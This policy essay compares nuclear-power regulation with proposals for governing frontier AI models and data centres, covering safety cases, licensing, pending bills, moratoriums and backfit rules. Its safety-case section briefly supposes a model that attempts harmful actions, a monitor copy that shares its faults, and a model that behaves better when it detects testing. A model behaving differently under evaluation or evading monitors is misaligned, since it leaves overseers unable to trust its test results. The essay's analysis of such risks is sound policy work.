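Hatz mainly concludes that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases differ. Critics often object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI is software with uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that people can still draw on nuclear history to find useful concepts, learn which mistakes to avoid and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. In one of the works she reviews, Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He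 concludes that AI developers shouldn't leave safety research until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind despite any secrecy. That lesson can hold even if models don't resemble bombs, as long as secrets leak from large projects.

Part of the over-regulation argument also applies to AI models. A regulator who keeps changing the requirements during a project will waste money, whether the project is a reactor or an AI model. But reactor costs would help predict how much only if the two kinds of project were much more alike. Delay was so expensive for reactors partly because construction took a decade, whereas training a model takes months.

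### Showing that a model is safe enough

The most useful nuclear practice for AI is probably "affirmative safety", a term Wasil and colleagues use in a work Hatz reviews. A regulator sets a maximum acceptable risk, and the company can't go ahead until it shows that its activity falls below that limit. Engineers call the company's written argument and supporting evidence a safety case. British nuclear regulation relies heavily on safety cases, while the NRC combines detailed rules with estimates of risk.

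One of the NRC's benchmarks is that a reactor should have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of serious damage to its core. To estimate that chance, engineers list the ways an accident could happen and multiply the probabilities of each step. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years, each of its two backup generators fails 1 time in 50, and workers fail to restore power in time 1 time in 5. The chance of an accident of this kind is:

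1/20 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/5 = 1 in 250,000 per year

That is well within the limit, but the calculation assumes that the two generators fail independently. If a flood or a shared defect makes both fail together 1 time in 200, the chance rises to 1 in 20,000, which is half of the total allowance. Shoreham's broken crankshaft and the flooded generators at Fukushima show why engineers have to check this assumption.

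A safety case for a frontier model could use the same method. Suppose a model attempts something seriously harmful once in 10 million tasks. A second AI system monitors the model and misses 1 attempt in 100, and the security controls fail to stop 1 in 100 of the missed attempts. At a billion tasks a year, the model would cause serious harm about once a century. But if the monitor is a copy of the same model and shares its faults, it might miss half the attempts, and serious harm would then occur about once every two years.

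Reliable failure rates are much harder to obtain for AI than for nuclear power. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves less than once in 10 million tasks, a developer would need about 30 million realistic tests without a failure. Even those tests could mislead if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves better than usual. The easiest way to argue that a model is safe is therefore to show that it lacks the ability to do serious harm, which doesn't require estimating how often it would misbehave. Developers can make that argument less often as models become more capable.

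A company can also follow the procedure and still ignore the danger. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese regulation before Fukushima, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. They recommend that AI developers document how they investigated risks and why they accepted them. They also suggest a voluntary system in which developers who meet high standards receive a cap on their liability and certification from a federal body. The cap is questionable because it would leave victims of a very large accident without full compensation, as the Price-Anderson Act does, and weaken the developer's reason to prevent one.

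A set threshold helps developers because they know when they have done enough. Under ALARA, companies could face pressure to keep reducing doses that were already legal. A regulator who lowered the threshold whenever models became safer would recreate that problem.

### Khlaaf's argument and the fear of licensing

Heidy Khlaaf, who later co-wrote the AI Now Institute's report on reactor approvals, argued for applying nuclear safety methods to AI in a TIME essay, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (Khlaaf, 2023). She explains that nuclear safety engineers assume small failures can combine into catastrophes, so regulators check every component, including the concrete. She argues that if developers can't stop current models from discriminating or making cyberattacks cheaper, they aren't ready to control more powerful ones. She also accuses AI companies of inconsistency, noting that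 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed licences for very capable models while complaining that the EU's AI Act would over-regulate existing ones.

Yet Khlaaf opposes a general licensing scheme. AI systems consist of ordinary hardware and software, so she expects such a scheme to cover far too much and restrict basic computing tools to a privileged few. She would instead apply existing safety methods to high-risk uses of AI.

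The incidents of 2026 support her point about small failures, since a badly configured test was enough to let models into outside systems. She is less convincing when she describes nuclear methods as "ready to be adopted any day". An inspector can compare a pump with its specification, but a model has billions of weights, and nobody can say what each one is supposed to do. Checking every software component could also reproduce the paperwork that made nuclear-grade parts so expensive. Regulators could answer her objection to licensing fairly simply, by requiring licences only for models above a high threshold of computing power or ability. They would have to keep raising a computing threshold, because a fixed one would cover more developers every year as chips became cheaper.

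Licensing alone didn't stop nuclear power, although other critics fear it would stop AI development altogether. Utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the early 1970s under a system that required two licences. Long reviews and changing requirements did more damage, and delay could be an even bigger problem for AI. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, discuss a system that would require approval for training a model, publishing its weights and offering it to customers, and they worry that administrative procedure is too slow for AI. An 18-month review, the Trump administration's target for reactors, would be quick for a plant that will run for decades, but an AI model would be out of date by the end of it.

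A refusal would also cost an AI developer less than it would have cost a utility with a finished reactor, because the developer could add safeguards and apply again, or use the same chips to train another model.

### Licensing without a licensing law

The United States began to control the release of frontier models in June 2026, without a law designed for the purpose. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

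Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. They returned on 1 July, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system and argues, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank sympathetic to the technology industry, had reached a similar conclusion in June.

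The description is fair, because a company that expects to lose access to its market if it refuses a request isn't really a volunteer. But the system has been far quicker than nuclear licensing. GPT-5.6 went from limited release to approval in 12 days, while utilities that applied for a reactor construction permit in 1970 waited an average of more than three years.

The secrecy of the administration's AI framework is harder to defend. Reactor builders in the 1970s complained about the growing number of regulatory guides, but they could read them. The administration agreed its framework with large AI companies in August and doesn't plan to publish it, so much of the industry doesn't know which models it covers (Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026)). The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's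 secret rules for AI model release* (2026)). Some of the hacking tests probably have to stay secret, since publishing them could help attackers, but that doesn't justify hiding the deadlines or the grounds for refusal. Developers can't design a model to meet a standard they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat rival companies equally.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* is more favourable to the order, noting that any workable mandatory system would need a government test of when a model becomes dangerous.

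### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills on frontier models that members of Congress had proposed by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Approval and standards | Who tests the models |
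|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval required before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Models must meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies |

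The MONITOR Act is closest to the NRC's system because a developer would need permission before acting. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), the bill's sponsor cites developers' loss of control over AI agents as a reason to legislate. The FRONTIER Act relies more on disclosure and audits. Its first version, introduced in July with a Republican sponsor, would have set national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

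The SAFE AI Act would most directly do what some supporters of a data-centre moratorium want, by letting a regulator limit how fast a company's models improve or how much computing power and other inputs go into them. The regulator could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Companies could still build data centres for other work. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

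Hashim and colleagues mainly object that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. But a regulator needs time to hire people. The Atomic Energy Commission had too few staff to handle the surge in reactor orders in the late 1960s, so applicants waited longer. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to build up their expertise and legal powers now and avoid heavy regulation until they know more. Their approach would have helped in the 1960s, but it depends on officials acting in time once the danger is clear. The draft Act partly addresses the risk of delay by giving the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

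All three bills could repeat a mistake from nuclear history by putting the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up, and Japan's regulator had a similar conflict of interest before Fukushima. An independent agency would be safer, although it would take longer to set up.

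A fourth proposal would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That could work for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't shut down other people's copies.

Congress is unlikely to pass any of these bills before its term ends in early January, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. In a September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), more than a dozen organisations asked the Senate for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), by the journalist who leads Transformer's coverage, argues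 that Anthropic's draft could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today.

### What one accident can do to an industry

People who cite nuclear power as a warning against regulation usually overlook the damage that accidents did to the industry. Fukushima is much stronger evidence of this than Three Mile Island. It led Japan and Germany to shut down reactors that the accident had not damaged, whereas American utilities had already stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island. A 2023 opinion piece in Gizmodo argues that few countries will use nuclear energy because the public first knew it as a bomb, and that AI needs rules before it makes a similar first impression. The first claim fits the history poorly, since utilities ordered hundreds of reactors in the decades after Hiroshima.

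After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities believed that an accident at any plant would hurt them all. Before the end of that year, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and give it a confidential rating. Chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because of the utilities' shared risk.

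An invented example shows why such companies need common rules. Suppose ten equal AI companies together face a 5% annual chance of an accident that would lead governments to stop the whole industry for two years. Precautions that cost 4% of revenue would reduce the chance to 2%. If all ten companies adopt them, each avoids an expected loss of 6% of a year's revenue:

(5% − 2%) × 2 years = 6%

So the precautions are worth their cost to the industry, even without counting harm to others. But a company that takes them alone removes only a tenth of the extra risk. It pays 4% to avoid a 0.6% loss, so it does better by waiting for the others.

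American reactors became more reliable after 1979. They produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, while emergency shutdowns became much rarer. The improvement wasn't all due to INPO, because the NRC also demanded changes and utilities had strong financial reasons to run their plants more. INPO's influence also depended on the NRC. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect, before the NRC shut the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then helped to force out the utility's leaders. Neither organisation noticed in time that acid was eating through the steel lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found a large cavity in 2002.

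AI companies would find it harder to copy INPO. Most utilities had regional monopolies in 1979, so they could share their mistakes without helping a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a detailed account of a failure might reveal how a model works. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Hashim and colleagues. If a developer can choose its auditor and replace one it dislikes, the auditor will have less power than INPO, because utilities could not choose their INPO inspectors.

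## What rules for data centres does the nuclear record support?

The history of reactors supports rules, which can be strict, that regulators settle before construction and can't easily change afterwards. It counts against halts with no end date and forcing projects on places that refuse them.

Legislators have moved quickly from attracting data centres to restricting them. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that only 11% of 473 recent bills offered or increased incentives, compared with 32% of the bills he had reviewed a year earlier. By August, local governments had passed more than 530 laws that ban or restrict data centres, according to a Heatmap count cited in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*

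The table compares seven options.

| Option | Harm it addresses | Who decides | How predictable is it? | How easily can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended moratorium | Almost any, including fear of AI itself | Governor, legislature or local council | Poor, because nobody knows when it will end | Easily in law, but somebody has to act |
| Moratorium with an end date and a task | Harms that officials don't yet understand | The same | Good, if the date is binding | It ends by itself |
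| Federal override of local refusals | Loss of projects that would help people elsewhere | Congress or a federal agency | Good in law, worse if local officials resist | Only Congress can repeal it, and the buildings stay |
| Faster permits | The cost of delay | The agency that issues the permit | Good, if the agency has enough staff | The procedure easily, a mistaken approval hardly at all |
| Fixed standards | Noise, water use and pollution | State or local regulators | Very good | Easily for new projects |
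| Developer supplies its own power | Higher bills and strain on the grid | State utility regulators | Fair, since fuel and equipment may arrive late | Hard once the power plant exists |
| Benefit agreement | Local burdens without local gains | The developer and the host community | Very good once both have signed | Only if both agree, or in court |

### Pauses with and without an end

Texas has the largest open-ended pause. In September Governor Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits until three other bodies had gathered the information they needed (Hawkins, 2026, *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*). A month earlier, *Data center audit lacks specifics* (Cobler, 2026) reported that policy experts doubted the audits would slow the industry much, because the state had released so few details. Oregon's governor has also asked her environmental regulator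 to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium.

Officials have a good reason not to set an end date for a pause. They can't know in advance how long it will take to understand a problem, and a company can simply wait out a fixed deadline. But a pause with no end date can last for decades. In 1976 California stopped approving reactors until the federal government had a permanent way to dispose of used fuel. The government never found one, and the ban was still in force in 2025. Wisconsin took 33 years to repeal a similar law and West Virginia took 26. These bans probably did little harm for most of that time, since hardly any American utility wanted a reactor. Data centres are in much greater demand, so a forgotten ban would do more harm. The federal moratorium bill has the same weakness as California's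 law, because it would make developers wait for Congress to do something else.

New York has paused permitting for large data centres while the state finishes its environmental study of them. Lawyers disagree about the study's deadline. Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) finds none in the order, while Kosek and Lee's *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (2026) says the final study is due within 12 months. Both say the pause ends when the study is complete, so a delay to the study would prolong the pause.

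The legislature's bill also orders a study, but its one-year pause runs from a fixed date, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The pause could therefore end before the study had produced any findings. An earlier proposal would have kept the pause in place until the state had completed a study, with nine regional hearings, and written regulations (JD Supra's *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits*).

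A better design would combine the two, with the pause lapsing on a fixed date unless legislators voted to extend it after seeing how far the study had got. Waiting is worthwhile only if the study has a fair chance of settling the question, and a second vote would make legislators check whether it does. The main objection is that an agency friendly to the industry could delay the study until the pause ran out.

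Rules can still change during a pause. Foley points out that a developer who designs a New York project to fall just under the order's 50-megawatt limit could still face the bill's 20-megawatt limit. Reactor builders also complained about changing rules, but they often had to rebuild finished work, whereas this developer would mostly have to change drawings. A pause is therefore a good time to write rules. In September Governor Hochul announced new requirements for data-centre companies to report safety information and incidents (Hallum (2026), in *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York*). More governments are now acting before a developer has proposed anything, according to Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*.

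### Overriding a local refusal

A federal override would let a national agency approve a data centre that a town had rejected, or forbid towns to ban data centres. Congress has not created such a power. The closest recent example is a state power over wind and solar farms in Michigan. Since late 2024, developers there have been able to seek a state commission's approval for large projects if local governments won't approve them under rules at least as lenient as the state's.

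The argument for overriding local refusals is that towns have little reason to consider users elsewhere, who would lose out if nearly every suitable county refused. Nuclear power shows why an override might still fail. Federal law kept towns from rejecting reactors on safety grounds, yet Suffolk County stopped the Shoreham plant after its owner had spent more than $5 billion. In 1983 the county decided that nobody could evacuate the area safely, and it refused to help plan for an emergency. The NRC granted a full operating licence in 1989, but by then the utility had agreed to close the plant, which never sold power commercially. A data centre also depends on local roads, water and goodwill, so a county whose refusal was overridden would have other ways to resist.

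Congress seems more likely to strengthen local vetoes. In June Representative Rob Bresnahan, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed a bill to protect towns from developers who sue them after a refusal (Ripon Advance's *Bresnahan’s Local Control Protection Act addresses data center development* (2026)). A small borough that can't afford such a lawsuit may approve a project its residents oppose. Even the libertarian magazine Reason, which defends data centres, doubts that states will overrule towns to get them built. States have done so for housing, but Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) considers data centres too unpopular.

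A narrower law could work better. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 lets towns decide where mobile-phone masts go, but they must decide within a reasonable time, give written reasons backed by evidence, and not exclude the service altogether. A similar law for data centres would stop a council from ignoring an application for years but still let it reject a bad site.

### Faster permits

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which directed federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and offer federal land for them. Its effect is limited because most data centres are on private land and need state and local approvals.

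Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 2026 proposal with 17 sets of changes, one of which would let a company "bank" an approved reactor site indefinitely. The NRC would still treat information that goes out of date, such as population and earthquake data, as settled for only 20 years. A county could similarly approve an industrial site in advance, with published limits on power, water and noise. Developers would know where they could build, and residents could argue about the site before a company had spent money on it. The county would have to update its water data much more often than every 20 years.

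Another NRC change would let companies build parts with no important safety role before they have a construction permit. This could save months, but it would be a poor model for data centres. Seabrook's owner kept building during a dispute partly because it thought a half-built plant would be harder to stop, and a data centre developer could put the same pressure on a town.

An agency can also speed up a review by covering less. Setting a deadline and hiring more reviewers can shorten a review without making it less thorough, but the NRC's separate proposal on environmental reviews would dramatically reduce their scope as well as their length, according to Holland & Knight (2026). That may be reasonable for a familiar reactor on an existing site. A town that has never had a data centre has more to learn, and if its review leaves out water use, it may discover the effects only after the data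 centre is running.

### Standards that a developer can read in advance

Under a fixed standard, regulators set a limit and approve anything that stays within it. In 2025, for example, Memphis limited xAI's turbines to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Such a limit gives a company a clear target and its neighbours something to enforce, which the requirement to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" often failed to do.

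A limit on the sound that reaches a house, with a separate limit for low-pitched hum, would protect people more directly than a buffer. Representative Ro Khanna's proposed "Data Center Bill of Rights", a non-binding resolution, calls for a 2,500-foot buffer around homes and schools (TechRadar's *A step too far?*). A distance is easy to check on a map, but a circle of that radius covers about 450 acres, so a single farmhouse would rule out a very large site. Moving a small source of noise from 500 feet away to 2,500 reduces the sound by about 14 decibels. If quieter fans achieved the same reduction at 500 feet, the neighbours would be no worse off and the developer would need much less land.

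Fixed limits can also become outdated. The NRC says many of its numerical limits reflect what engineers knew when it wrote them, and it now proposes to let companies show that another method is equally safe. That flexibility suits the data-centre industry, which changes its cooling systems every few years, provided the developer has to prove the result.

### Requiring developers to supply their own power

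A state can refuse to connect a data centre unless its owner builds or buys enough new supply. New York is considering a version of this in its Energize NY proceeding, which will require data centres to pay more for their energy or supply their own, according to the American Public Power Association. The US House has overwhelmingly passed a milder bill that would make state regulators consider charging data centres for the cost of their electricity (News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026)), though regulators could still reject the idea.

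The condition protects households if an expected data centre never opens, and it appeals to voters. The campaign group GoodPower and the pollster Data for Progress asked people whether they would accept different hypothetical projects. Protecting electricity rates won much more support than replacing gas with solar power, according to Heatmap News' *GoodPower Is Sussing Out What People Actually Want from Data Centers* (2026). This conflicts somewhat with the Salata Institute's finding that people care more about how a data centre would affect local life. People may want both, and their reactions to a hypothetical project may not last once a real one arrives.

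Supplying a data centre separately from the grid is wasteful, though. Suppose it always needs 300 megawatts and buys 100-megawatt generators that each break down 5% of the time. With four generators it would run short for about 120 hours a year, and with five for about 10. To avoid the longer shortfall it would need two spare generators, or 67% spare capacity, whereas a utility usually aims for 15 to 20% because its customers share the spare plants. If the generators burn gas, the neighbours also breathe the exhaust. A large-load tariff, which charges the data centre for new supply on the shared grid, would usually protect households with less waste.

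### The backfit rule

These measures are easiest to apply to new projects. Rules for existing data centres need more care, because changing a finished building costs more than changing a plan. The United States has had a rule for this problem in nuclear regulation since 1970, and the NRC overhauled it in 1985.

The rule, 10 CFR 50.109, covers changes to a plant, its design or its procedures that result from a new requirement, or a new interpretation of an old one, after the plant has its construction permit. As eCFR's *Backfitting* sets out, the NRC normally has to show two things before it can impose such a change:

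1. The change would substantially increase the overall protection of the public.
2. The increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at that plant.

The analysis has to consider factors such as lost operating time, construction delay, workers' radiation doses and whether the change would make the plant more complicated. The NRC can skip the analysis in three cases: when a plant doesn't meet existing rules, when the change is needed for adequate protection of the public, and when the NRC is redefining what counts as adequate protection. If a plant is not adequately safe, the NRC has to act whatever the cost, though the owner can usually choose the cheapest effective remedy.

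A court enforced that last point in 1987, when it struck down the 1985 version of the rule for improperly letting the NRC consider economic costs (ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987)). In 1988 the NRC adopted a revised rule that lets it weigh costs only for protection beyond the adequate level. NRC (1998) described the rule as substantially unchanged ten years later.

The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the NRC and utilities disagreed about what counted as a backfit. It wanted a precise definition and a designated official who would approve each new demand on the basis of a written analysis. Such a procedure makes it harder for an individual inspector to impose an expensive change informally.

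Some expensive rules pass the test. After 1988 the NRC required plants to prepare for a "station blackout", the loss of both grid power and backup generators. NRC (1997) later estimated that companies spent slightly less than $5,000 for each person-rem of radiation exposure avoided, about the same as the value of the benefit. A few plants spent $5 million to $10 million each, which pulled up the average, so the rule was probably good value at some plants and poor value at others. A rule whose estimated benefits roughly equal its costs can still guard against a real danger, since a station blackout later caused the meltdowns at Fukushima.

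Regulators can also use the exceptions to avoid the test. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered better vents at some reactors as a matter of adequate protection, which required no comparison of costs and benefits. It justified a later order for stronger vents by comparing costs and benefits, and used an administrative exemption to require instruments in fuel pools, according to an NRC list of orders. All three orders may have been sensible, but companies can't rely on a test that officials can easily avoid.

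Having no power to require backfits is worse. Before Fukushima, Japanese regulators could not legally force existing plants to meet new safety standards. Japan's parliament gave them that power in 2012.

### Applying the test to a data centre

Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre has gas turbines that emit 300 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, legally. The state proposes pollution controls that would remove 90% of this, or 270 tons. If each ton does $10,000 of harm, the benefit over 15 years is:

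270 × $10,000 × 15 = $40.5 million

The equipment costs $12 million to install and $500,000 a year to run, for a total of $19.5 million over the same 15 years. The rule passes because a 90% cut is substantial and the benefit is about twice the cost.

Lost operating time could reverse that result. AI data centres need to earn at least $7 billion a year per gigawatt, so this one needs about $13.5 million a week. Closing it for one week would bring the total cost to $33 million, and the rule would still pass, but a two-week closure would bring the cost to $46.5 million, and the rule would fail. The state could avoid the problem by letting the owner fit the controls to one turbine at a time.

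Suppose the state wants to raise the pollution cut from 90% to 95%. That would remove only 15 more tons a year, worth $2.25 million over 15 years. If the change cost $6 million, it would fail both parts of the test. But if the turbines had no valid permit, or pollution in the nearby air exceeded the legal health limit, the state should act without this analysis.

A data-centre version of the rule would start protecting a project when it received final approval. Earlier protection would encourage developers to file plans for projects they might never build. The best argument against such a rule is that it favours companies that build early, before anyone has written good standards. Data centres offer a way to avoid this that reactors didn't, because their owners replace most of the computers about every five years. A state could apply a new noise or water standard at the next major refit,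 when the change would cost less.

Small towns could not do this analysis themselves. A state agency would have to do it for them and publish its figures so that residents and companies could challenge them.

### Benefit agreements and Finan's advice

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises a town money, jobs, noise limits or other benefits, usually in return for local support. New York's order required a state agency to write guidance for towns negotiating these agreements, covering road and other infrastructure improvements, child care and direct payments. Bresnahan's bill would make such an agreement a condition of federal tax incentives.

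The developer can easily afford to pay local residents generously. If a one-gigawatt campus paid $10 million a year to a town of 5,000 households, each household would gain $2,000 a year, and the campus would spend about 0.1% of the revenue it needs. Residents could also trace this benefit to the building, which they cannot do with a better chatbot.

A town's part-time officials may negotiate with a large company's lawyers, perhaps in secret, and accept too little. The people who hear the fans may also live across the town line and get nothing. An agreement is more useful if the town publishes it before the vote, residents can enforce it, and it binds any later owner of the site. It should add to the standards on noise and pollution and never replace them, since a benefit such as a new school gymnasium doesn't reduce the noise at night.

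Ashley Finan, who helped launch a federal centre for testing new reactors at Idaho National Laboratory, thinks AI companies should learn from how nuclear developers lost people's trust. In an essay for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, Finan (2026) argues that "transparency cannot be an afterthought". She recalls that a county commission formally requested information about reactors that companies might build nearby. Her team sent the documents and offered to meet, and she describes the conversation as constructive.

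Her advice to data-centre developers has three main parts. They should talk to a community early and tell it how much power and water the project needs, which power lines it requires, and how many jobs and how much tax revenue it will bring. They should design local benefits that people can see. And they should make clear who pays, so that the cost of serving a data centre doesn't "quietly fall" on households and small businesses. She says these steps are a way to build things that last, not a reason to slow down.

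One friendly meeting is weak evidence that openness wins consent. Seabrook's residents approved their plant unanimously in 1972, but large protests followed. Early disclosure may also give opponents more time to organise. It is still sound advice, even if residents refuse, because a developer loses much less by learning of determined opposition before buying land than during construction.

### Does asking for consent work?

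A nuclear waste repository is harder to site than a data centre, because it lasts for thousands of years and few people want one. Several countries first tried to impose a site. In the United States, Congress picked Yucca Mountain in 1987 and overrode Nevada's formal objection in 2002. The government spent about $15 billion on the project, but the site has never taken any waste.

Finland gave the host municipality an absolute veto over a nuclear waste repository. Eurajoki's council voted 20 to 7 in favour in 2000, and Finland has since built the repository there. Sweden's waste company left two northern towns after they voted no, and won Östhammar's approval in 2020. Canada began asking for volunteers in 2010, and 22 communities expressed interest. In 2024 it chose a site in Ontario with the agreement of the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation.

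These successes don't show that consent works everywhere. Eurajoki and Östhammar, unlike Ignace, already had nuclear plants, so their residents knew the industry and many depended on it. Consent can also fail when governments disagree about who should give it. In England, two borough councils voted in 2013 to continue the search for a site in Cumbria, but the county council stopped the search. Canada's process took 14 years, which no data-centre developer would accept. But ignoring a refusal hasn't been quicker. The NRC licensed a private storage site in New Mexico in 2023 over the state's objections, and the company gave up on it in 2025.

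Offering money can even reduce consent. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Swiss towns whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository. About 51% said yes, but only 25% did when offered annual compensation. Some people had apparently been willing to accept it as a civic duty and disliked being paid for it. This is less likely with data centres, because few people think of hosting one as a duty. Payments may still look like a bribe if the developer offers them before answering questions about noise and water.

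The best practices from waste siting are to ask several communities at once, pay for independent advice, and let each community withdraw until a known deadline. A data-centre company could do this within a year. After the withdrawal deadline, the town would be bound too, which would spare the company the late reversals that hurt Seabrook.

### What both sides could accept

People who fear over-regulation mostly want to know the rules in advance and get a prompt decision. People who fear under-regulation want rules that are strict enough, and a way to tighten them when new dangers appear. These aims are compatible. A state could publish limits on noise, water and emissions, require data centres to pay for the supply they need, and give local governments a deadline to accept or refuse each project. Once a project had approval, new demands would have to pass a backfit test, with exceptions for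 illegal operation and serious threats to health. If the state lacked the information to set the limits, it could pause approvals until a fixed date.

Parts of this already have support from both sides. The House bill on electricity costs won votes from both parties. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told Axios it was working on how to show its commitment to principles including open dialogue with communities, paying a fair share of power costs and using water efficiently. The Georgetown Climate Center suggests similar measures could address some complaints before anyone proposes a moratorium.

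The two sides would still disagree about how strict the limits should be, and about local vetoes, because a company that meets every standard will resent a town that refuses it anyway. I expect those who want to slow AI itself to agree even less, because this package would allow any data centre that met the limits and found a willing town.
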